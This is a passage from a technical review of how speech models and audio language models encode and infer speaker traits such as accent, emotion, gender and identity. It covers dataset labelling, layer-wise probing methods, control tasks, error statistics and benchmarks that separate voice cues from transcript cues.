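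Zhang and colleagues got accuracies as high as 99.0% for 11 accents in VCTK but no higher than 29.5% for the eight dialects in TIMIT, where guessing gives 12.5%. American dialects may be harder to tell apart, but the two datasets were also split differently. VCTK has no official division into training and test data, so the team split its clips at random. With 400 sentences from each person, almost every voice in the test data was also in the training data, so a model could score highly by recognizing a speaker and recalling that speaker's accent. TIMIT's official split keeps training and test speakers separate.

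Nationality is a worse label than accent, though researchers still use it. *ParaMETA* (Lou, Paik and colleagues, 2026) classifies it alongside emotion, age and gender. *Vox-Profile* argues that nobody can reliably infer nationality from speech, particularly among multilingual people and in diasporas. A woman who grew up in Glasgow and later became a Canadian citizen still sounds Glaswegian, and her daughter, born in Toronto, may not. The difference matters when an official uses a voice to judge where someone comes from.

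Marmor and colleagues did something similar when they predicted politicians' birthplace and religion from WavLM vectors. Accuracy was 84.9% for birthplace and 94.8% for religion, almost the same as always guessing the most common answer. Yet the classifiers correctly identified 78.4% of speakers born in the former Soviet Union and 75.2% of Muslim speakers. The team suggests that Russian and Arabic accents may explain this. If so, the religion classifier detects a first language associated with religion in this parliament, and it could fail on a Muslim politician who grew up speaking Hebrew.

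### Emotion

Emotion is the hardest of the five traits to label because only the speaker has direct access to it. As substitutes, researchers have used the emotion an actor was told to express, listeners' judgements, and the speaker's own report.

CREMA-D contains about five hours of speech from 91 actors, and RAVDESS uses 24 actors, who deliver set statements in eight emotional states such as calm, happy and fearful. Each recording is labelled with the emotion the actor was told to express. Because an actor says the same words angrily and happily, acted speech is well suited to testing whether a model uses the voice rather than the words. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes RAVDESS as valuable where control matters, but notes that acted expressions may miss the complexity and spontaneity of real ones. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MSP-Podcast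 Corpus* that actors given set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotyped emotion. MELD, which uses scripted television dialogue, has some of the same problem, and its words also vary with the emotion.

Busso's team spent ten years collecting an alternative, MSP-Podcast, which has 409 hours of speech from more than 3,600 podcast speakers, cut into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds. At least five people rated each turn. They chose one main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral and "other", and rated the turn from 1 to 7 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). The label is the emotion that most raters chose. The refund caller sounded more tired than angry, but "tired" isn't on the list, so one rater might choose "neutral", another "sad" and a third "other".

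Raters often disagreed, and 48,180 of the 267,905 turns (18%) had no winning emotion. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.411 for the main emotion. Busso's team considers this high for natural speech with so many options. The figure may overstate agreement on everyday talk, because the team had used emotion-recognition models to pick out turns likely to be emotional. In a test set without that step, almost half the turns were neutral and kappa fell to 0.294. In 2021, the team found signs of bots among its crowdsourced raters. It eventually discarded 44,968 ratings from 430 workers and replaced them with ratings from trained students.

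If five listeners can't agree on a clip's emotion, there is no correct label to score a model against, so competition organisers usually remove the clip. *MATER* (2025), an entry in an emotion competition based on this corpus, describes a test set of 3,200 clips balanced across eight emotions. The organisers had excluded clips that were labelled "other" or lacked agreement, so the score applies only to speech whose emotion listeners can agree on.

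The number of labels and the kind of speech make as much difference as the model does. Zhang and colleagues used one model, WavLM-Large, on three corpora. (IEMOCAP consists of conversations between pairs of actors.)

| Corpus | Speech | Labels | Guessing | Accuracy | Unweighted average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Acted conversations | 4 | 25% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | 5 | 20% | 61.5% | 36.3% |
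| MELD | *Friends* dialogue | 7 | 14.3% | 51.5% | 26.2% |

MSP-Podcast's balanced test set has eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Busso and colleagues' WavLM baseline reached 37.3% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.356. The 2025 competition drew 93 teams. The *Vox-Profile* team built one of the best systems and reports a macro F1 of 0.428 for it and 0.392 for a version that used the voice without the words. Scores on IEMOCAP are harder to compare because it has no official split into training and test data. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 80.77% of papers using that corpus gave results nobody could reproduce.

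Even if raters agreed more, they could still be wrong about what the speaker feels. Psychologists have debated for decades how well expressions reveal emotions, mostly in studies of faces. One tradition, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that each of a small set of basic emotions has a characteristic expression that people recognize across cultures. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other critics argue that people express the same emotion in many ways, that one expression can accompany several emotions, and that observers use context to infer what someone feels. On this view, detecting a raised voice reveals little about the speaker's emotion. Defenders of the basic-emotion view reply that expressions can be informative without being infallible, and that experiments with posed photographs and a handful of labels understate how much people convey in natural settings.

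Evidence from speech is mixed on whether listeners detect what speakers feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared listeners' ratings with speakers' own, using the concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. In MuSE, a corpus of 273 monologues whose speakers rated their feelings immediately afterwards, listeners and speakers did not agree on arousal, which the paper calls activation (−0.04), and agreed moderately on valence (0.30). In IEMOCAP, where actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, agreement was much higher, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. However, someone watching a recording of herself is partly in the position of an outside observer, so this agreement is weaker evidence that listeners detect what speakers feel.

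Models trained on listeners' labels show the same gap. A WavLM model that El-Tawil's team had trained on such labels scored 0.48 for arousal on MuSE against other listeners' ratings, but 0.03 against the speakers' own reports. This is a problem for any product meant to detect distress, because arousal is the part of emotion that the voice conveys best. On podcast speech, the same model scored 0.65 for arousal, about twice the score of two models that used the words instead.

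The defenders have a better case with valence. When speakers talked about something personally important to them, estimates of valence by the language model gpt-oss-20B agreed with the speakers' own reports at 0.8. For unimportant topics, agreement was near zero. But the model worked from transcripts, so the result is mainly evidence about words. The model also decided which topics counted as important, and the researchers checked those labels only by reviewing a random tenth of them for obvious errors.

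An "emotion recognition" score on listener-labelled data measures how well a model predicts the emotion listeners would hear. That is useful for an assistant that should avoid sounding cheerful to someone who sounds upset. Testing whether a model can tell how a caller feels requires speakers' own reports, which are rare. El-Tawil's team knew of only two audio corpora that included self-reports on scales such as arousal and valence.

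### Identity

For identity, the label is a name or number for each person. The standard corpus is VoxCeleb1, which *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) describes as more than 100,000 utterances by 1,251 celebrities, taken from YouTube. The cues include the resonances of the speaker's throat, mouth and nose, their usual pitch and pace, and small habits of pronunciation. If both clips of a speaker come from one interview, a system can match the microphone and room instead of the person, so good tests use clips from different days. Busso's team collected several podcast episodes from the same speaker where it could, partly for this reason.

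A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The shop might use one to compare a caller's voice with the recording on file under the name she gives. The system computes a similarity score and accepts the caller if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. An equal error rate of 1% means that, at a single threshold, the system rejects 1% of same-speaker pairs and accepts 1% of different-speaker pairs.

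On the original VoxCeleb1 test, the equal error rate fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with ECAPA-TDNN. For a large speech model with all its parameters retrained, *KanAdapter* (2026) lists error rates of 0.49% on the original test, 0.44% on an extended version and 1.58% on a hard version.

Small differences between such figures mean little. That study also reports 2.25% on the original test for LoRA, a popular method that adapts a model by training a small addition to it. *Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (2026) reports 0.65% for LoRA on the same test, so the result depends heavily on how a team builds and trains its comparison systems.

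Celebrity interviews are also a fairly easy test of speaker verification. Marmor and colleagues compared recordings of politicians speaking in parliament with recordings from years earlier, using only other speakers of the same sex as impostors. The best system's equal error rate rose from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years. A bank that keeps one voice sample for that long should expect more errors, though changes in the parliament's microphones may account for some of the rise.

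Speaker identification is the task of matching a voice against a list of enrolled speakers. In the simplest version, the speaker is certain to be on the list and the system picks the closest match. Testers usually report how often the system ranks the correct speaker first. With 100,000 enrolled speakers, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. In practice, the speaker may not be on the list, so the system must also be able to report that it found no match.

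A false-match rate that is tolerable for verification becomes useless here. Suppose the rate is 1%. An impostor who claims to be a particular customer faces one comparison and has a 1% chance of passing. If a stranger calls and the system searches all 100,000 enrolled voices, it makes 100,000 comparisons, and the expected number of false matches is

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

If the caller is enrolled, the system will probably find her, but she will be one of about 1,001 matches, so each has roughly a 0.1% chance of being her. The retrained model's equal error rate on the original VoxCeleb1 test is 0.49%. At that rate, a search for someone who isn't enrolled would still return about 490 names.

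The system could use a stricter threshold. A false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce an average of one false match per search for a stranger, and about 63% of those searches would return at least one wrong name. Reducing that share to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 10 million. The 63% and 1 in 10 million figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true because some people's voices resemble many others. A threshold that strict would also reject many more genuine matches, and the equal error rate doesn't show how many. Verifying such a low rate would take tens of millions of comparisons between different speakers.

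## Training a probe on a model's internal layers

A researcher who has labelled recordings and a suitable score can train a probe. For example, to test whether gender can be predicted from wav2vec 2.0's internal layers, a researcher might have 1,000 volunteers each record 20 sentences and state their gender.

### From recordings to a score

The researcher first divides the volunteers, not the recordings, into three groups: perhaps 700 people to train the probe, 150 to choose a layer (the validation group) and 150 for the final test. She then freezes the model, so its weights no longer change, and runs every recording through it.

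The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 transformer layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A four-second recording therefore becomes about 200 vectors per layer. Averaging them over time gives one vector per layer. If *h(l,t)* is the vector that layer *l* produces for frame *t*, and the recording has *T* frames, the average is

*x* = (1/*T*) × [*h(l,1)* + *h(l,2)* + … + *h(l,T)*]

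The researcher usually rescales each of the 768 numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using figures from the training speakers only. The linear probe is then

*p* = softmax(*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* is a grid of weights with one row per label, and *b* has one extra number per label. Multiplying by *W* and adding *b* gives a score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If a clip scores 2.0 for "woman" and −1.0 for "man", the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. With two labels, the probe has 2 × 768 weights and 2 extra numbers, 1,538 in all. Training adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the correct label across the training clips.

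She trains one probe on the input to the first transformer layer and one on the output of each of the 12 layers, and compares all 13 on the validation speakers. She then scores the best probe once on the test speakers. If she chose the layer by its test score, that score would overstate how well the probe works, because luck has usually helped the best of 13 scores.

Dividing the training and test data by speaker matters because a probe can learn to recognize individual speakers instead of the trait. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, trained linear probes for traits such as gender, age and dialect on short smart-speaker commands. The probes did far better on the speakers they had trained on than on new ones, because they had learned which group each familiar voice belonged to. To prevent this, the team reduced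 each vector to five numbers and trained two classifiers on them, one for the trait and one for the speaker's identity. Training adjusted the five numbers to help the trait classifier and hinder the identity classifier, so the probe could no longer rely on recognizing individuals.

Some corpora have no speaker labels, so researchers can't ensure that the training and test sets contain different speakers. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which probes transcription models, used random splits for these corpora and acknowledges that this may have inflated the scores for gender and accent in early layers.

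Identity probes are the exception to the rule that training and testing should use different people. A probe can only identify speakers who were in its training data, so the test must use new recordings of the same people. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the vectors separate a fixed set of known voices, which is easier than recognizing whether two recordings of unfamiliar voices match.

### Linear or multilayer, which frames, which layer

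A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors. A multilayer probe has one or more small hidden layers before its output, so it can also find a trait that depends on nonlinear combinations of the numbers in a vector. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because the probe may be doing part of the computation itself. Alain and Bengio argued for linear probes because they test what is easy to read from a layer. Many researchers train both. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, used a multilayer probe for phonemes in HuBERT, then removed its hidden layer as a check. At each of the three points in training where they compared the two probes, both did best on the same layer.

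Averaging over time suits speaker traits because they last for the whole recording, while individual speech sounds largely cancel out. But including frames without speech can weaken the signal. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) padded short clips to 30 seconds and averaged over the padding as well. For a five-second clip, five-sixths of the averaged frames contain no speech, so the probe scores may understate how much trait information the vectors hold.

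Herron's team compared five ways of choosing frames. Using the whole recording worked best, and a full second of speech was much better than a single frame. Except for easy traits such as gender, the first second was more informative than the last, which contradicts an earlier finding that the final frames hold the most speaker information. Every command in the data began with the same wake phrase, which the team suspects made voices easier to compare.

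The best layer often scores only slightly higher than many others. For each peak in Gemma, Rahul and colleagues also report the surrounding range of layers that score at least 95% as high. For gender, the peak was layer 8, but the range ran from layer 1 to layer 33, so "gender is in layer 8" would be a poor summary. For dialect, the range covered only layers 8 to 10.

### Baselines and control tasks

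The simplest control is a baseline that always predicts the most common label, scored on the same test speakers. It can show that a score is better or worse than it looks. Rahul's team got a macro F1 of only 0.25 for the eight American dialects, but the baseline got 0.035.

Comparing a model with an untrained copy, which has random weights, shows how much of a probe's score comes from training. This baseline can be hard to beat, because a random network scrambles the sound without destroying all the information in it. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that speaker identity became easier to read in the later layers of untrained models, perhaps because those layers average over more of the recording. Their probe identified speakers less accurately from the late layers of wav2vec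 2.0 than from an untrained network.

Tanibata and colleagues found the same pattern by probing models at different points in training. They trained a probe to predict whether a speaker's pitch at each moment was above or below that person's own median. After 100 training steps, when the model had learned almost nothing, the probe on the best layer already reached an F1 of about 0.74, compared with about 0.85 at the end of training. For phonemes, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Most of the information the pitch probe uses is therefore available with almost no training, while most of the phoneme information develops during training.

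A control task tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied a text model called ELMo, whose vectors seemed to reveal whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random type and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language helps with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The selectivity score is

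selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling it was given, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

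Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity was easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

When the training and test sets include clips of the same people, the layer where voices are easiest to recognize may look best for every trait. To test for this, a researcher can toss a coin for each speaker, label all of that person's clips "heads" or "tails", and measure how well a probe trained on some of the clips predicts the labels of the others. If it does better than chance, the probe can memorize speakers. It can do no better than chance on speakers it wasn't trained on.

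*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language and rewards pure memorization, because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. This objection is weaker for stable speaker traits, because a person's accent does stay the same from clip to clip. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem that does apply to speaker traits. Control accuracy fell substantially when the probe read vectors from a random model, so control accuracy reflects the vectors as well as the probe's capacity to memorize.

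Researchers still use the formula, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives it in the same form. Rahul and colleagues ran a simpler control, with shuffled labels, at every layer. Shuffling shows how well a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the audio. But if the labels are shuffled clip by clip, one speaker's clips can get different labels, so the control can't reveal whether a probe memorizes voices.

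### Judging a large study

A probing analysis of 11 self-supervised models covered 1,327 speakers and six attributes, including identity, gender, pitch and emotion. Its main finding is that early layers hold basic acoustic properties and middle layers hold more abstract traits. In the larger models, identity becomes readable again in the deep layers. For several attributes, probes on the middle layers scored higher than probes on embeddings from models built to recognize speakers.

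The recordings come from a corpus described in *TextrolSpeech* (2023), which combines two collections of ordinary read speech, LibriTTS and VCTK, with five collections of emotional speech. The corpus builders labelled clips without emotional content "neutral". Since the emotional collections supply about 16% of the data, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right about 84% of the time if the test clips had the same mix. An emotion accuracy of 85% would then be barely better than that program's. Macro F1 would show the problem because it gives each emotion equal weight, however few clips it has.

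The emotional and neutral clips in the mixture mostly come from different collections, so a probe could learn the recording conditions instead of the emotion, as it could with merged accent corpora. Scoring the probe only within the emotional collections, or holding one of them out of training, would test for this.

Probing for pitch has a similar problem. *TextrolSpeech* labels pitch as high, normal or low based on its distribution across the whole corpus. Women's voices will fill most of the "high" group, so a probe that detects gender will get much of the pitch task right. Tanibata's team avoided this by comparing each speaker's pitch only with that speaker's own median.

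The study divides its data by utterance, which is correct for identity but lets the probes for gender, pitch and emotion be tested on voices from their training data. They could therefore score well partly by memorizing speakers. A linear probe on vectors of *d* numbers can usually fit any two-way labelling of up to about 2*d* points, if the points are not specially arranged. For a model with 768 numbers per vector, that is about 1,536 points. If each person's clips lie close together, the probe could memorize a random two-way label for each of 1,327 speakers. The gender scores are probably still reliable, since probes in other studies do nearly as well on new speakers. Scores for traits that are harder to detect in new voices are less reliable.

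Then there is the size of the test set, which has 200 utterances. When a probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent clips, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 test clips, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4.2 points either way, and a score of 84% has a margin of about 5.1. An emotion probe that scores 88% would not be clearly better than one that always predicts "neutral". The test can include at most 200 of the 1,327 speakers in the identity task, so at least 1,127 voices are never tested.

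Small test sets cause the most trouble when researchers look for the layer where a trait is easiest to detect. Suppose a large model has 25 sets of vectors, counting the input, and a probe's true accuracy is 90% on each. If the errors were independent, the best of the 25 probes would score about 94% on 200 clips by luck alone. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but a peak two or three points above its neighbours on a test this small is not evidence that the trait is concentrated in that layer.

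The comparison with speaker embeddings needs the same care, because the researchers report the best layer of each self-supervised model, while an embedding is a single vector. An embedding also usually contains fewer numbers, so its linear probe has fewer weights. The result is still plausible, because training a model to place all recordings of one person together favors discarding whatever varies between them, such as mood and momentary pitch. The broad pattern across 11 models is also much more reliable than any single accuracy, since a lucky choice of clips is unlikely to produce the same curve in every model.

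### How the pattern changes from layer to layer

Bourrel and colleagues probed three transcription models, each with 24 transformer layers, on Common Voice clips, with different speakers for training and testing. Each cell gives the best layer and its macro F1.

| Trait | Whisper-medium | HuBERT-large | wav2vec 2.0-large | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 9 (0.941) | 12 (0.939) | 10 (0.924) | 0.500 |
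| Age, five bands | 13 (0.397) | 8 (0.375) | 6 (0.354) | 0.199 |
| Accent, mostly by country | 17 (0.696) | 13 (0.649) | 11 (0.544) | 0.190 |

Most probes perform best on layers in the middle half of the network, and no single layer is best for every trait. Probes predict age much better than guessing, but far too weakly to give a useful estimate of a stranger's age.

Probes predict pitch best from much earlier layers when the target is absolute frequency. In the fully trained models that Tanibata and colleagues examined, the first of 12 layers was best, with an R² of 0.89 in HuBERT and 0.92 in wav2vec 2.0 on speakers who were not in the probe's training data. Information about pitch relative to the speaker's own range was spread across all the layers and was slightly stronger in the middle. Probes identified phonemes best from the upper-middle layers. The middle of the network therefore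 seems to convert raw sound into something closer to speech units, and a speaker's general pitch level becomes harder to read exactly while the rises and falls remain.

Probe results for speaker identity vary more between models than those for any other property. In Gemma, a linear probe identified which of several hundred speakers was talking 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at the last layer, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Gender was still almost perfectly readable at the last layer. The study of 11 models found that identity becomes readable again in the later layers of the largest self-supervised models. Pasad and colleagues saw the deepest layers of wav2vec 2.0 become more like the input again, which suggests that the last layers may need details the middle layers don't, including the speaker's voice, to pick out a hidden piece of the original sound.

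Results for wav2vec 2.0 disagree, though. Mohamed and colleagues found identity hard to read in its late layers, while *Beyond Decodability* found it easier to read there than in the early ones. They may have used different versions of the model. Mohamed's team lists its model as "base-960h", a name also used for a copy fine-tuned for transcription, and *Beyond Decodability* found a decline in that kind of copy too. Comparing layer curves therefore requires knowing which version each team used.

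Fine-tuning affects some traits more than others. Herron and colleagues found that training for transcription made gender and age harder to read in the later layers but left dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status about as readable as before. Training to identify speakers kept gender and age readable but did not make the other traits easier to read. They explain that accent and dialect change which sounds a speaker produces for a given word, so information about them helps with transcription, while differences in pitch mostly get in the way. Some traits were barely readable even before fine-tuning. The probes found no sign of ethnicity in several models' vectors and never consistently found socio-economic background.

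In *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026) trained linear and multilayer probes on each layer of a frozen 12-layer Whisper encoder that they had earlier adapted to Kazakh. Emotion scores were highest in the middle layers, 4 to 6, and fell afterwards. The multilayer probe scored higher on emotion than the linear one at most layers, but peaked at the same layers. Speaker identity scores were close to perfect in layers 2 to 5 and then declined slowly. Gender scores were near the maximum at almost every layer, and age scores showed no statistically significant difference between layers.

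For age and gender, the study correctly puts no speaker in both the training and test data, but its Common Voice sample is very small, with 806 clips from 31 people. Testing on a fifth of the speakers leaves about six people for five age groups, or barely one voice per group. The published statistics imply about 80 test clips for these traits. A test this small can't show whether age is equally readable at every layer, because it could miss real differences between layers.

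The emotion result rests on more clips, 1,381 before the split, and the differences between layers are highly statistically significant but small. Kendall's *W*, which measures how consistently the layers rank across clips, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same ranking for every clip), was 0.031 for the linear probe. The recordings are controlled emotional speech made for training voice synthesizers, so they probably exaggerate the cues. The peak agrees with earlier work on other models that the team cites, which is a better reason to believe it than the small *p*-value. The team did not probe the original Whisper, so the study can't show whether adapting the model to Kazakh moved the emotion information to different layers.

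### Speaker and speech sound in separate directions

Averaging over time works as well as it does partly because of how the models arrange information. Each vector can be pictured as a point on a map. If moving east changes only who is speaking and moving north changes only which sound they make, a probe can identify the speaker from the east–west position without knowing the sound. Directions at right angles are called orthogonal. Real models use hundreds of dimensions, and several may encode each kind of information.

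Mohamed and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with 40 speakers of read English. They averaged all the vectors belonging to each speaker, which gave 40 central points, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those points differed most. They did the same for 39 speech sounds. Then they removed the speaker directions one at a time. If *Y* holds the central points of the sounds and *v* is a speaker direction of length 1, the points that remain are

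*Y′* = *Y* − (*Yv*)*v*ᵀ

After each removal, they measured how much the sounds still differed from one another. The cumulative residual variance is the area under the curve of this remaining variation plotted against the share of speaker variation removed. A value of 1 means that removing speaker variation leaves the differences between sounds unchanged.

All six trained models scored high, meaning that their main speaker directions were close to right angles with their main sound directions. This extended earlier work on LSTM models, an older type of network. The comparison with untrained models was necessary because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are already nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. In an untrained version of one model, CPC, the main speaker and sound directions were strongly aligned, so training had separated them. An untrained HuBERT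 already scored fairly high in its final layers, so the result is weaker evidence of an effect of training for that design.

The separation seems to help phoneme probes more than speaker probes. Within each trained model, phoneme probes did better on layers with more separation, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 in the transformers. The corresponding measure was not significantly related to speaker accuracy in any single model.

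A later paper, *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), applied the same measure to lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, as well as to phones and speakers. *Beyond Decodability* cites it as evidence that wav2vec 2.0 keeps identity apart from tone and phones. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, that such models might generally keep phonological, speaker and acoustic information in separate subspaces. By contrast, Herron's team found that in a middle layer of one WavLM model, the main directions for gender, dialect and age correlated strongly with those for identity, as one would expect if those traits account for much of the difference between voices. Erasing identity without erasing gender, or the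 reverse, may therefore be harder than erasing either without losing the words.

### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe beats its baselines on new speakers, a simple program can recover the trait from those vectors, for voices and recordings like those in the test. That may be all that matters for privacy. If the refund caller's bank stores vectors instead of recordings, and a probe can identify speakers well from them, the vectors are still personal information.

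A high probe score doesn't show which cue the probe used. Gender correlates with pitch, age with the recording equipment people own, and emotion, in *TextrolSpeech*, with the collection a clip came from. A probe could therefore score well even if the model represents only the correlated property. Probe scores also don't show which property matters more in the model. In *Beyond Decodability*, probes on the smaller wav2vec 2.0 recovered identity with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and phonemes with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores can't be compared directly because the tasks have different labels and difficulties.

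*Beyond Decodability* proposes reversing the usual probe with an encoding probe, which predicts the model's vectors from a list of known features, such as the speaker, phonemes, acoustics and grammar, and measures the share of variation those features leave unexplained. The researcher then drops one feature and refits the probe. If dropping the speaker labels barely increases the unexplained share, the labels explain little that the other features don't, even if identity is easy to decode. The method compares features on one scale and controls for overlap between them, but only for features on the list. It still shows only association, and the measured contribution of speaker information varied widely with the model's training objective and the dataset.

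Bourrel's team showed that a probe can read a trait from a model's layers even when changing that trait there has little effect on what the model does. They added a fixed vector to wav2vec 2.0's representations of men's speech at layer 4 of 24, in the direction the probe associated with women's speech. At the next layer, the share of these clips that the probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. The word error rate of the model's transcription rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%, and by the last layer the probe classified about 40% of the clips as female with or without the vector. The best of 22 selected settings closed less than a tenth of the gap it was meant to close. In Whisper, how easily sex could be read from a layer was almost uncorrelated with how well intervening there worked (a correlation of 0.004), although for age in HuBERT the two were correlated.

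## Separating the voice from the words in a model's answers

A correct answer about a speaker may come from the voice, the words or neither. If the refund caller had said, "As a grandmother, I can't carry a kettle back to the shop", a model could describe her as a woman over sixty from those words alone. It could also do so without using her voice or what she said about herself, if it gives the same description of everyone who complains about a kitchen appliance.

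A model can sometimes answer from the words alone, even when the task seems to depend on sound. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) describes a published task that asks about stress in a recording. Its answer key used the dictionary stress of single words, which a model can usually work out from text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92.5% of 40 items correctly when given only the transcripts.

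### Four controls

The easiest control is a transcript-only baseline, like the one Billa ran on dialogue from *Friends*. If a pipeline that reads only the transcript scores as well as a model that receives the audio, the benchmark provides no evidence that the model used the voice. On Billa's sarcasm clips, such a pipeline was right 60.0% of the time, while two models that received the audio, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, scored 52.8% and 57.7%.

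The baseline should use the same language model as the system under test. Otherwise the comparison mixes what the audio adds with differences in how well the two language models reason. Billa measured agreement between Ultravox and a transcript pipeline on sarcasm clips. Kappa was 0.25 when the pipeline used a different language model and 0.55 when it used Ultravox's own, so much of Ultravox's apparent independence from the transcript came from the mismatch. A model can also disagree with its pipeline without using the voice. Qwen2-Audio's answers showed almost no agreement with those of its matched pipeline beyond chance (a kappa of 0.05), but they were barely more accurate than random guessing.

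A transcript also omits more than the tone of voice. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, ran Whisper on 150 staged calls in which the important cue was the delivery, a hesitation or the speaker. None of the added fillers or repetitions reached the transcript. A model that beats this baseline may therefore have relied on an "um". Mangla's own test gives each system both the audio and the exact script, and measures how much the audio improves its actions. It then subtracts the improvement, if any, that a transcribing pipeline shows on the same calls:

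(audio − script) for the system − (audio − script) for the pipeline

The result has to be above zero by more than chance would explain, and 11 of 23 current systems passed.

Another control is to have many people say the same sentence. If each speaker reads every sentence, the words can't indicate who is speaking, so a score above guessing must come from the sound, though that includes the microphone and the room as well as the voice. A low score is harder to interpret, because a seemingly neutral sentence can bias a model towards one answer. The models in *Voice or Stereotype?* did badly on gender because of sentences that merely fitted a stereotype.

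Testers can also make the words unintelligible, usually by playing the recording backwards. This preserves the average pitch, the loudness and much of the quality of the voice, so a correct answer can't have come from the words. A wrong answer shows little, because backward speech is unlike anything in most models' training data, and reversal turns a rising pitch into a falling one. Replacing the recording with noise or silence is a weaker control. As Peng and colleagues point out, it removes the voice along with the words, so a drop in the score shows only that the model relied on the recording.

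The strictest control uses words that contradict the voice, such as a man's voice saying "as a grandmother". The voice and the words then point to different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. An answer that matches the voice can't have come from the words, but a model that follows the words may still have detected a man's voice and given it less weight.

### LISTEN and the default to "neutral"

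*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025; published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026) applied several of these controls to emotion. Its benchmark, LISTEN, contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions. In the neutral-text condition, actors say bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In the matched condition, the words and voice express the same emotion. The mismatched condition uses sarcastic and ironic speech from television, in which the words and voice conflict. The paralinguistic condition uses laughs, sighs and other sounds without words.

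The team tested five models that accept audio (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5) and gave a sixth, Qwen3-Instruct, only the text. The table gives the range of scores for the five audio models when they had the audio without a transcript.

| Condition | Accuracy from audio | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 16.5–34.9% | 16.9% |
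| Matched | 30.7–42.4% | 26.5% |
| Mismatched | 35.8–38.5% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7–22.7% | 32.6% |

When the models had only the text of the neutral sentences, the correct answer was always "neutral", and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 96.6% of the time. With the audio, the correct answer was usually another emotion, but the model still chose "neutral" for a large share of clips. To allow for such tendencies, Chen's team calculated the score expected from giving the model's same mix of answers in random order. If *pᵢ* is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and *qᵢ* is the share of clips with that label, the expected score is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ*. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the neutral sentences, this was 12.8%. The model scored 34.9%, well above that, so it did get some information from the voices.

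The best evidence that words interfere comes from adding a transcript to the audio. The transcript only repeated what was already in the recording, but Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the neutral sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so the interference isn't universal.

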